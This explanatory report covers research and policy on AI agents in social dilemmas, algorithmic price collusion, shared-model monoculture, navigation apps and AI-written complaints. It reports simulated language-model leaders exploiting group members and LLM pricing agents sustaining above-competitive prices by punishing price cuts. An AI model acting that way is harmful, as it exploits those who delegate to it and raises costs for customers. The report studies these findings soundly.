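In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues had five language models play the six-player collective-risk game at different levels of risk. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and they had nothing to gain from it. Several models could correctly identify the more profitable strategy when asked, but their contributions changed little.

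A group of such models can look cooperative without responding to its partners or to the stakes, which makes it fragile when different models meet. If every agent contributes exactly its share, a single agent that stops in the last round can make the whole group fail. Instructions made some difference. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote game strategies for users who wanted their assistant to be either selfish or collective-minded. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The games involved contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss, and harvesting a resource that recovers only if enough agents hold back. In the table, 0% is the lowest possible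 total payoff and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish assistants took over in all three games, partly because of how the games calculate payoffs. In the public-goods game, the pool doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group, so an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, which other users then copy because their payoffs are high.

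Huynh and colleagues kept each game at six players but enlarged the population of agents from which the players came, and found that a larger population can favour cooperation. Within a single group, whoever contributes least always earns most, so users who compare themselves only with their own group will copy the free rider. In a larger population, users can also see that groups with many free riders fail, and at moderate and high risk the model that contributed exactly its share did best. The effect of adding agents therefore depends on whether they share one resource or form more small groups.

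In Willis and colleagues' simulations, the agents could not communicate or recognise each other, and their users cared only about payoffs. Real users may stay with a familiar product or refuse to use a selfish one. The simulations show where imitation leads under these conditions, but not how quickly a real market would reach the same outcome.

### Agents that choose their own leaders

Agents may also hand decisions to other agents. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) simulated 30 AI agents that could stay independent or join a group under a leader. An independent agent lost 1 per round, while a group split the same loss equally. Members also lost 0.6 per round by giving up control, and a leader could exploit any member by taking a further 0.4 per round. Exploited members had to leave after five rounds.

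In a group of seven, a member whom the leader treats fairly gains about 0.26 per round compared with staying independent, while an exploited member loses about 0.14. The threat of members leaving should restrain the leader more in a small group, because each departure raises the leader's share of the cost by more. The share rises from 0.33 to 0.50 when a group shrinks from three members to two, but only from 0.10 to 0.11 when it shrinks from ten to nine. With these payoffs, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that a group must have at least three members to be worth joining and at most seven for the threat to work.

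In ten simulations, the agents' groups kept growing, losing members and forming again instead of settling at this size. At least two groups of this size existed at the same time in 117 of 200 periods. When all agents started under one leader, leaders captured 104% of the gains from sharing costs, so members as a whole were worse off than if they had stayed independent. When agents started out independent, leaders still captured 92%.

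Leaving was a weak punishment because leaders could replace the members they lost. Agents also could not see how a leader had treated others, so an exploitative leader did not get a bad reputation. Being able to choose a leader therefore protects members only if they can find out how each leader behaves and if leaders cannot easily replace those who leave. GPT-6 Luna, which ran the simulations, chose to exploit additional members in 32% of the leaders' decisions. Given the same situations, the larger GPT-6 Sol did so in 42%. Sol's written explanations mentioned more often than Luna's that new members would replace those who left.

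### Why some groups cooperate and others do not

Fixed rules help when people would otherwise give up after a disappointment, but they hurt when a group needs a late correction. Combining fixed rules with some discretion may work better than either alone. For example, an agent could keep a promised minimum contribution but let its owner add to it. This would stop owners from contributing less than they promised and still let the group make up a shortfall, although none of these experiments tested it.

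Vague goals reduce honesty when cheating is profitable and the person delegating can avoid explicitly asking for it, but they don't necessarily reduce cooperation in general. The models in Huynh and colleagues' basic game received no stated goal and mostly shared the burden equally. A company that tells its agent to maximise profit also gives it a broad goal, but that goal discourages restraint.

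Competition among users favours whatever behaviour the rules reward. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once. The researchers then added ways to make cooperation more rewarding, such as contracts that transfer money between players, or a mediator to which players can delegate. Under these arrangements, selection for higher individual payoffs increased cooperation.

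Delegating to a mediator can solve a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player 0. The mediator announces that it will cooperate if both players delegate to it, and will defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, even a selfish opponent does better by delegating too, which earns 2, than by staying out, which earns at most 1. Contracts and mediation worked best in the experiments, whereas cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing.

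The mediator works because both players know its plan in advance. But knowing only that the other side uses AI can reduce cooperation. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,552 people, who trusted and cooperated less when they knew they were playing against a language model. The players in Zhu and colleagues' study did not know which offers came from an AI, and telling them might have made them more suspicious and reduced the gains.

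Communication can reduce this distrust. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. Cooperation rose from 49% to 84% when people could chat with the model before playing, and was then no lower than with a human partner. Rules that require agents to identify themselves may therefore work better if people can also question the agents and learn what they will do.

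### What games leave out about firms and states

The experimenters choose the payoffs, so a game can show how people or models behave in a dilemma but not whether two real companies face one. The stakes are also tiny. A participant in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, while a firm that cheats may gain millions and risk prosecution.

A firm or state also consists of many people, whose aims may differ. The employee who writes an agent's instructions may want to avoid blame, the manager may want lower costs, and the owners may want profit. Zhu and colleagues point out that professionals can have good reason to keep control of a negotiation if they will have to answer for the agent's mistakes. This accountability could make an organisation more cautious than the participants in their game, though it could be less cautious if it can easily blame the software.

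Most of these games give all players the same resources and end within about an hour, whereas countries differ greatly in power, deal with each other for decades and can change the rules. Countries' AI agents also may not be independent of each other. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that existing models usually treat artificial agents as separate actors, although one company may own many of them or interest groups may coordinate them. Simulations of price-setting and military crises use more realistic roles, but the researchers still decide what each side stands to gain.

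Few of these experiments include anyone outside the group, so they mostly count a larger joint gain as a success. Three people who trade chips more efficiently harm nobody, but rival sellers who cooperate may harm their customers.

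## Pricing software and shared models across firms

Antitrust law forbids rival sellers from agreeing to keep prices high, and it also limits what AI developers may agree on for the sake of safety. It usually allows sellers to keep prices high without an agreement if each finds that cutting them would be unprofitable, which economists call tacit collusion. People struggle to sustain tacit collusion in larger groups. In early laboratory experiments, it was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Pricing software may make tacit collusion easier. Firms that rely on the same supplier or model can also follow the same advice and make the same mistakes.

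### How a program learns to punish a price cut

In the earlier example of two firms that compete on price, each charges 32 and earns 968. If both charged the cartel price of 43, each would earn 1,089. A firm that cut its price to 34.75 while its rival stayed at 43 would earn about 1,225, a gain of 136 for one period. But if both charged 32 for the next two periods, it would earn 121 less in each than at the cartel price, or 242 less in total. High prices can therefore last without an agreement if each firm expects a price cut to start a price war.

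Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Learning went as follows:

1. Each program's table had a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. That made 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of present and future profit.
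2. At first the program chose prices at random. Over time, it more often chose the price with the highest estimate in the current row.
3. After each period, the program updated the cell it had just used.

In the main experiment, the update rule was:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

Suppose a program's estimate for a price cut is 6. The cut earns 0.4 now, but the rival responds with a low price, and the best estimate in the row for that situation is only 5. The new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.4 + 4.75), or about 5.87. After enough such updates, keeping the price high has the better estimate.

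The programs' profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by charging about 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without a memory, which could not punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that punishment, rather than a failure to learn, kept prices high.

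More competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The figure of 85% fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The main reason to doubt that this happens in real markets is how slowly the programs learn. With mid-range settings, they needed 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changes its price every hour. But prices started to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it.

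### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time. The rule helps drivers find cheap fuel, but it also gives pricing software every rival's current prices. AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that the software raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

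An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), reported the figures for two-station markets. Margins did not change when only one station adopted pricing software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted. These stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The delay and the matching of price cuts are both consistent with the software having learned to punish cuts.

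This resembles a coordination game for the stations, because neither earns a higher margin unless both adopt the pricing software. Drivers pay for the higher margins but have no say in whether the stations adopt it.

The study is the best field evidence available, but it is indirect. Station owners did not disclose whether they used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Stations might also have adopted the software just as local conditions were improving. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters is unlikely to base its decision on conditions around one station. The estimates also depend on how adoption is defined. The 2021 draft classed about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at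 9%. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put these figures at 20% and 15% in a later summary with the same title. The result for markets where every station adopted barely changed.

Nobody outside the industry knows whether competing stations bought the same pricing software. If they did, the supplier may have been coordinating their prices, and a regulator could act against that one company. If they bought different software, separate programs learned to avoid price wars, which existing law hardly covers. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts.

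The estimated rise in margins is an average over periods when costs rose and periods when they fell, so it already takes into account the faster price cuts that sellers could cite in defence of software. A program that tracks the price of crude oil, for example, can lower the pump price the same day. The 2021 draft also found that the highest prices fell at stations without local competitors.

Passing on a cost cut also doesn't prove that firms are competing, because a cartel can do it too. In the example above, if the cost per unit falls from 10 to 7, the competitive price falls from 32 to 30 and the cartel price falls from 43 to 41.5. The cartel's customers still pay 11.5 more than the competitive price.

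### Language models as price-setters

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier pricing programs often needed long training and rivals could exploit them, whereas a language model can start setting prices from instructions in ordinary language. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, set prices. They told some agents, here called patient, to maximise profit over a long period and others to maximise it over a short one.

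| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
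| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between agents in patience, data or type of program more than halved the price rise. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Real firms differ in many ways, so experiments with identical agents probably overstate the danger. However, a supplier that sold the same agent with the same data to a whole industry would remove many of these differences.

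In October 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues reported a harder test in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Their sellers offered identical products and the cheapest seller got every sale, so each had a strong incentive to undercut the others. Most standard learning programs ended up charging close to cost, but one method kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself.

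With language models, prices depended on how the researchers set up the agents. Agents that saw all recent prices, including the rival's, and chose a price every period kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose a set of probabilities from which the system drew prices. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards cost. In some mixed pairs, one agent held its price high and the other repeatedly sold just below it, so both prices stayed above cost. A regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could therefore miss other causes of high prices, such as how much price history the agent sees and how often it acts.

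Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini still responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. They also point out that there is little public data because firms started using language models for pricing only recently, so nobody yet knows how common high prices of this kind are outside the laboratory.

### Landlords with the same adviser

Sellers can coordinate prices without sophisticated software if they all take advice from the same company. RealPage, a US software firm, recommends rents to landlords and property managers. According to the Oregon attorney general's statement in Oregon Business Report's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026), users had to give it information that competitors normally keep secret, such as current rents, discounts and which flats were about to become vacant. The plaintiffs allege that RealPage pooled this information to recommend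 rents and pushed managers to accept the recommendations automatically.

Such data can weaken competition even if landlords never speak to each other. A landlord with empty flats normally cuts the rent for fear that tenants will go elsewhere. If the data show that nearby buildings are full, the software can recommend waiting instead. The effect is larger when many landlords use the software. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage for about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham metropolitan areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

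In 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage under existing antitrust law. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* describes the department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage. The company may not market software that uses competitors' sensitive data if the data are less than a year old or relate to active leases, and a court-appointed monitor supervises it. RealPage did not admit liability. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

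The settlement did not bind the states. Nine of them, including Oregon and North Carolina, are still suing, and in October a judge denied RealPage's motion to dismiss their case. Tenants have sued separately. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish news report, says that a judge in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October to settlements in which 41 property firms will pay $359.9 million. The firms deny wrongdoing, and the case against RealPage continues. How far the software raised rents remains undecided because so many defendants have settled.

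Settlements in some of these cases can limit what plaintiffs can recover in others. In July, a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines but not damages for their residents, because private settlements had already dealt with those claims (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

Courts also disagree on how much plaintiffs must prove. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* explains the Justice Department's view that landlords can collude by adopting the same tool, even without direct contact. In summer 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a similar claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The ruling deepened its disagreement with the Ninth Circuit, so the same conduct may be easier to challenge in New Jersey than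 in California.

### State laws and city bans

Some states have passed specific laws rather than rely on general antitrust rules. California amended its antitrust act in 2025 to forbid using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. New York went further for housing. Its law, in force since December 2025, forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function", even without proof of a conspiracy.

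The broader New York rule is easier to apply but harder to defend in court. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it against landlords. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026), the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects to some extent, so the rule had to be a reasonable fit for its purpose. The rule probably failed that test because it covered software that uses only public data as well as software that pools landlords' secrets. The judge said the decision was close.

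New York can still enforce a separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete, for instance by supplying software for that purpose, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). The state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in late October, according to Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026).

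New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, is narrower. Its main provisions target software that uses competitors' private information, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks this may make the law harder to challenge on free-speech grounds.

Cities acted before the states, starting with San Francisco, which passed the first city ban on rent-setting software in 2024. Jersey City followed in May 2025 with an ordinance that also covers data from public databases. New Jersey's later law may preempt the ordinances in Jersey City and neighbouring Hoboken where they conflict with it. The Jersey City ordinance also has the feature that troubled the New York judge, although that ruling does not bind New Jersey courts.

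The three levels of government disagree mostly about which data pricing software may use. The federal settlement allows some old private data, New Jersey's law focuses on private data of any age, and Jersey City's ordinance also covers public data. A national software supplier has to adapt its product to each place or follow the strictest rule everywhere. A rule against pooling recent private data targets the clearest harm, but it would do nothing about programs that learn from public prices to punish price cuts, as the German ones seem to have done.

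### Ten lenders with one model

Algorithmic monoculture, mentioned earlier, can link firms even if they exchange no data. The term compares them to farms that all plant one crop.

Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. The lenders could make independent mistakes, or they could all follow the same model.

| | Ten independent lenders | Ten lenders with one model |
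|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with at least one wrong rejection | about 651 | 100 |
| People whom all ten lenders reject | almost certainly none | 100 |

The total number of mistakes is the same, and most applicants have an easier time with the shared model. But 100 people cannot get a loan from any lender, however often they apply. Independent human review could solve much of the problem. If a loan officer at each lender independently caught half of the model's wrong rejections, an applicant the model had wrongly rejected would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being turned down by all ten lenders. Review would make no difference if the officers always followed the model's recommendation.

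Shared models can hurt firms as well as applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire the best remaining candidate. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

An invented example shows how a more accurate algorithm can backfire. Three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate last 20% of the time, and the algorithm does so 6% of the time. Otherwise, both rank all three correctly. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire, with Firm A's first.

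| | Firm B uses its own evaluator | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses its own evaluator** | 7.80, 7.80 | 7.66, 8.22 |
| **Firm A uses the algorithm** | 8.22, 7.66 | 7.70, 7.70 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it. If both use it, a single mistake leaves the best candidate without a job, which happens 6% of the time. If each uses its own human evaluator, the best candidate goes without a job only when both evaluators make the mistake, which happens 4% of the time. The dilemma disappears if the algorithm's error rate falls below 4%. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under fairly general conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators will produce this dilemma, but they did not show that most algorithms do.

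### Evidence of shared mistakes

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that screened people with software from one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The software recommended that 4% of people who applied for ten positions be rejected from all ten. Applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring that share below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the software's decisions had been independent. Some positions used the same model, and even different models relied on the same online games, whose results the vendor stored and reused.

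When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each of these applicants got at least one recommendation, so they were not simply unsuitable for any job. A recommendation is not a job offer, though, and the data do not show who would have performed well.

Buying from different suppliers may not do much to stop firms' models from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got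 no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75^20) if the rankings had been independent.

The most persuasive reply is that when the number of places is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. If firms instead accept everyone above a fixed score, more people lose out under a shared algorithm, so the reply is weaker for loans than for jobs, since a bank can often lend to one more good customer. Hedden and Raghavan also note that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination, and that one built by combining many different algorithms could match or beat their separate use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes from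 a model of hiring that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. However, overall welfare may not fall even if the same few people are turned away everywhere.

### AI agents that trade alike

In financial markets, shared mistakes can also be dangerous because they happen at the same time. Suppose a fault in a trading model makes a fund sell a large holding in one year out of 20. If ten funds use separate models with independent faults, three or more will sell in the same year in only about 1% of years, and probably not on the same day. If they share one model, all ten will sell together in 5% of years. The average number of mistaken sales is the same, but buyers who can absorb one fund's sales may not be able to absorb ten funds' sales at once. The falling price can then prompt other funds to sell.

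In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify shocks, although it said AI could also make markets more efficient. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, treats correlated behaviour as one of the main ways AI could make the financial system less stable. In October 2025, it found that authorities' efforts to monitor this were at an early stage and lacked good data.

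Both bodies described a risk without measuring how much AI agents already trade alike. Two funds with the same model may still act differently if their instructions, holdings or time horizons differ. A shared model could even calm a market if it led funds to buy after prices had fallen too far. Regulators would need to know which models funds use, and for which decisions, to tell these cases apart. Many exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall, which gives people time to find out whether the fall was justified.

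## Crowded roads and overloaded public offices

Roads and public offices have limited capacity, just as a market can absorb only so many sales at once. AI makes it easy for people to take another detour or file another complaint, but the town that maintains the street or staffs the complaints desk gets no extra room or money.

### A shortcut that ends up saving nobody time

Suppose commuters can choose between a highway, which always takes 60 minutes, and a local street, which takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. If they split evenly, the street takes 30 minutes and the average journey is 45 minutes, the lowest possible average. But anyone on the highway can save time by switching to the street. If each driver minimises their own time, they all end up on the street, where the journey takes 60 minutes and residents get all the traffic.

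Navigation apps show drivers such shortcuts. Suppose only app users know about the street, and the app gives each of them the fastest route.

| Share of drivers with the app | Minutes on the street | Average journey in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | nobody uses it | 60 |
| 20% | 12 | 50.4 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 |
| 80% | 48 | 50.4 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 |

The first drivers to use the street save a lot of time and slow down few others. Once more than half of drivers use it, each additional driver delays the others by more time in total than that driver saves. A toll on the street worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would keep the split even, since either route would then be equivalent to a 60-minute trip. But whoever collects the toll would get the whole gain, so drivers might well oppose it unless they got the money back in some form.

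Simulations of real cities show a similar pattern, though not everywhere. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with different shares of drivers following an app. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at low levels of adoption, but for most services the benefits faded once adoption passed 60% to 80%. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps were lowest at 20% adoption and eventually rose to 9% above the level without any app. In Milan, Google Maps still cut emissions at full adoption.

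In these simulations, traffic moved to highways and main roads as adoption rose, and those roads' share of emissions in Florence doubled from 18% to 36%. These results don't support the common complaint that apps flood back streets. But Cornacchia and colleagues used routes based on typical traffic, so the apps could not send drivers around an unexpected jam, which is when a back street is most attractive. In a 2017 model, from *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, growing app use did move drivers from freeways to city streets, where traffic lights and stop signs slow them down.

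Navigation app companies could reduce congestion by coordinating their users' routes. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month Google experiment in ten US cities. On alternating days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments per city if another route took a similar time. This changed the recommendations for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that received the diverted cars.

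A shared supplier can thus help on the roads, but it may raise prices when competing sellers use it. The gains were small, however, and larger ones may require sending some drivers on noticeably slower routes. In the example above, an app would have to send half its users on the highway, which would take them 30 minutes longer than the street. Those users might switch to another app unless all users took turns on the slower route.

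### Towns that close their streets

In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey borough about a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York, barred non-residents from 60 streets during rush hours. Its police chief blamed apps for steering thousands of cars a day through the borough, which had only 18 officers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). Brazeal (2018), in *Roads for Residents Only*, reports that the ban calmed traffic but that small businesses complained of losing customers.

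The ban also hurt commuters from nearby towns. One from Edgewater sued, and told News 12 New Jersey that without the side streets she had to sit in traffic heading for New York (*Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*). In August, a judge struck down the ban because Leonia had not obtained permission from the state transportation department. An appeals court later sided with Leonia because the department had not investigated properly, CBS News' *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets* reports. The borough's lawyer said it had never enforced the ban, but apps had marked the streets as off limits, which may have kept many drivers away without any fines.

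Fremont, California, is a clearer example of how keeping traffic out of one place can push it into another. In one test there, Google Maps offered commuters a detour through the city that saved four minutes on a 32-minute drive, according to ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*. Fremont banned turns at six places and enforced the bans, which cut through-traffic by 70% to 90%, the city's public works director said in Government Technology's *Fremont Leverages STiR Waze Collaborations to Manage Congestion*. But a colleague said in ABC7 News' *City of Fremont says traffic apps cluttering side streets* that after one left-turn ban, the apps sent drivers straight on into another neighbourhood.

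The same can happen between towns. Suppose 1,000 cars cut through each of two neighbouring towns every morning. If the first town closes its streets to them, the second may get up to 2,000 cars, which gives it a stronger reason to close its own. If both do so, residents have quiet streets again, but every driver is back on the highway, where the trip takes 60 minutes. An authority responsible for both towns could instead let some traffic through, for example by charging a toll.

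Towns should also check that traffic has really increased. Britain's transport department published figures showing that traffic on London's minor roads rose by almost 60% between 2009 and 2019. A review later found no increase, according to The Independent's *Department for Transport data used for low-traffic schemes revised down*. The review also cut the estimated rise for the country as a whole from 26% to 10%.

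### Why a few more cases can cause long delays

A chatbot can now write a formal complaint in minutes, a task that used to take an evening and some knowledge of the rules. Peters points out in *Drowning in AI tide* that a resident could use AI to scan all planning notices within three miles of home and object to every application. The council would still have to consider each objection.

Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day, and that cases arrive at random and vary in difficulty. In the standard model of a queue:

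average days per case = 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

With 90 arrivals a day, a case takes 0.1 day from arrival to completion, and with 98 it takes 0.5 day. This 9% rise in arrivals makes the delay five times as long because a busier office has fewer quiet spells in which to catch up. Above 100 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 110, it grows by 10 cases a day and reaches 2,500 after 250 working days.

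Most of the extra delay falls on other people. If arrivals rise from 98 to 99 a day, the average time per case goes from half a day to a full day. The person who files the additional case waits one day, while the other 98 together wait an extra 49 days.

Longer letters can slow an office as much as additional ones. If each case takes 10% longer to handle, the office can complete about 91 a day instead of 100. If 90 cases still arrive each day, the delay rises from 0.1 day to 1.1 days.

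### What the counts show

The clearest evidence that AI has added to an office's caseload comes from Scotland. People can appeal to the Scottish Information Commissioner when a public body refuses them information. The commissioner received 1,084 appeals in 2025-26, up from 593 a year earlier. The commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of 'AI overload'* (2026) found evidence that AI had generated all 120 appeals that two applicants sent within two months. Without those 120, appeals would still have risen by 63%, and nobody has shown how much of that rise was due to AI. The commissioner's *2024-25 Annual Report* linked an earlier rise in demand to falling trust in public services, cuts to the staff who handle requests, and greater confidence in the commissioner's office.

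Chatbots' advice on where to complain seems to account for part of the increase in complaints to two European Union watchdogs. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025*. The Ombudsman believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the office to people who need help. Most of the complaints fell outside its powers. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* describes an even steeper rise at the EU's data protection watchdog, from 555 to 2,725. The watchdog linked the rise to AI tools and declared most of the complaints inadmissible.

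It is harder to tell whether AI has increased requests for information from the British government. Central government bodies received a record 94,526 requests in 2025, up from 83,041 (Markson 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). Part of this rise may be due to the defence ministry's transfer of millions of service records to The National Archives, where requests more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, looks only at government departments, where requests rose by 21%, and thinks AI was probably one cause.

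A poll by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, estimated that AI tools had suggested about one in eight recent requests. Even if none of those people would have asked without AI, this rough estimate implies that AI increased requests by only about 14%. Growth has also slowed. According to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), requests to departments rose by only 2% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and total requests fell by 10% because The National Archives received fewer.

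Other offices report increases but cannot separate AI from other causes. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expects 228,600 new complaints this financial year, 15% more than it budgeted for. It blames both AI and the cost of living, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. Employment tribunals received 14,000 new claims from individuals between April and June, 28% more than a year earlier, and had 70,000 cases open at the end of June, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). The tribunal figures do not show how many claimants used AI. Irish public bodies received 11% more information requests in 2025, but the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information* describes a 65% rise since 2014, a period that began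 long before chatbots.

Some of the most striking reports are anecdotes. A caseworker for a British MP said that half the emails the office receives involve AI. The head of an association of council lawyers said that complaints once ran to about two pages and most are now around ten times as long. If this is typical, the length of complaints may burden offices more than their number, but none of these offices has published figures on length or on the hours each case takes. In planning, Peters reports a confirmed AI-driven campaign that produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester in 2025, though this case doesn't show that such campaigns are common.

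### Claims that used to cost too much to make

Before AI, the effort of complaining deterred people with weak cases, but it also deterred many who had good reason to complain and lacked time, money or confidence in writing. AI can help both groups. England's Local Government Ombudsman told Peters that AI can be useful to people who struggle to put their concerns into words. One company charges £45 for an AI-written planning objection. Its co-founder says in The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* that this "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford a planning consultant.

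An office can receive a larger share of weak cases and still put more wrongs right. The European Ombudsman opened 415 inquiries in 2024, about 18 for every 100 complaints, and 492 in 2025, about 14 for every 100. Whether the 77 additional inquiries were worth the extra work depends on how long the other complaints took to sort and how much they delayed the valid ones.

There is less evidence that AI improves a person's chances. South Africa's financial ombud, who receives AI-written complaints of 150 pages or more, told a radio station that she knew of no case in which AI had helped the complainant succeed, according to iAfrica's *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations*. But she may not notice when people use AI to write short, clear complaints, or know who would not have complained without it.

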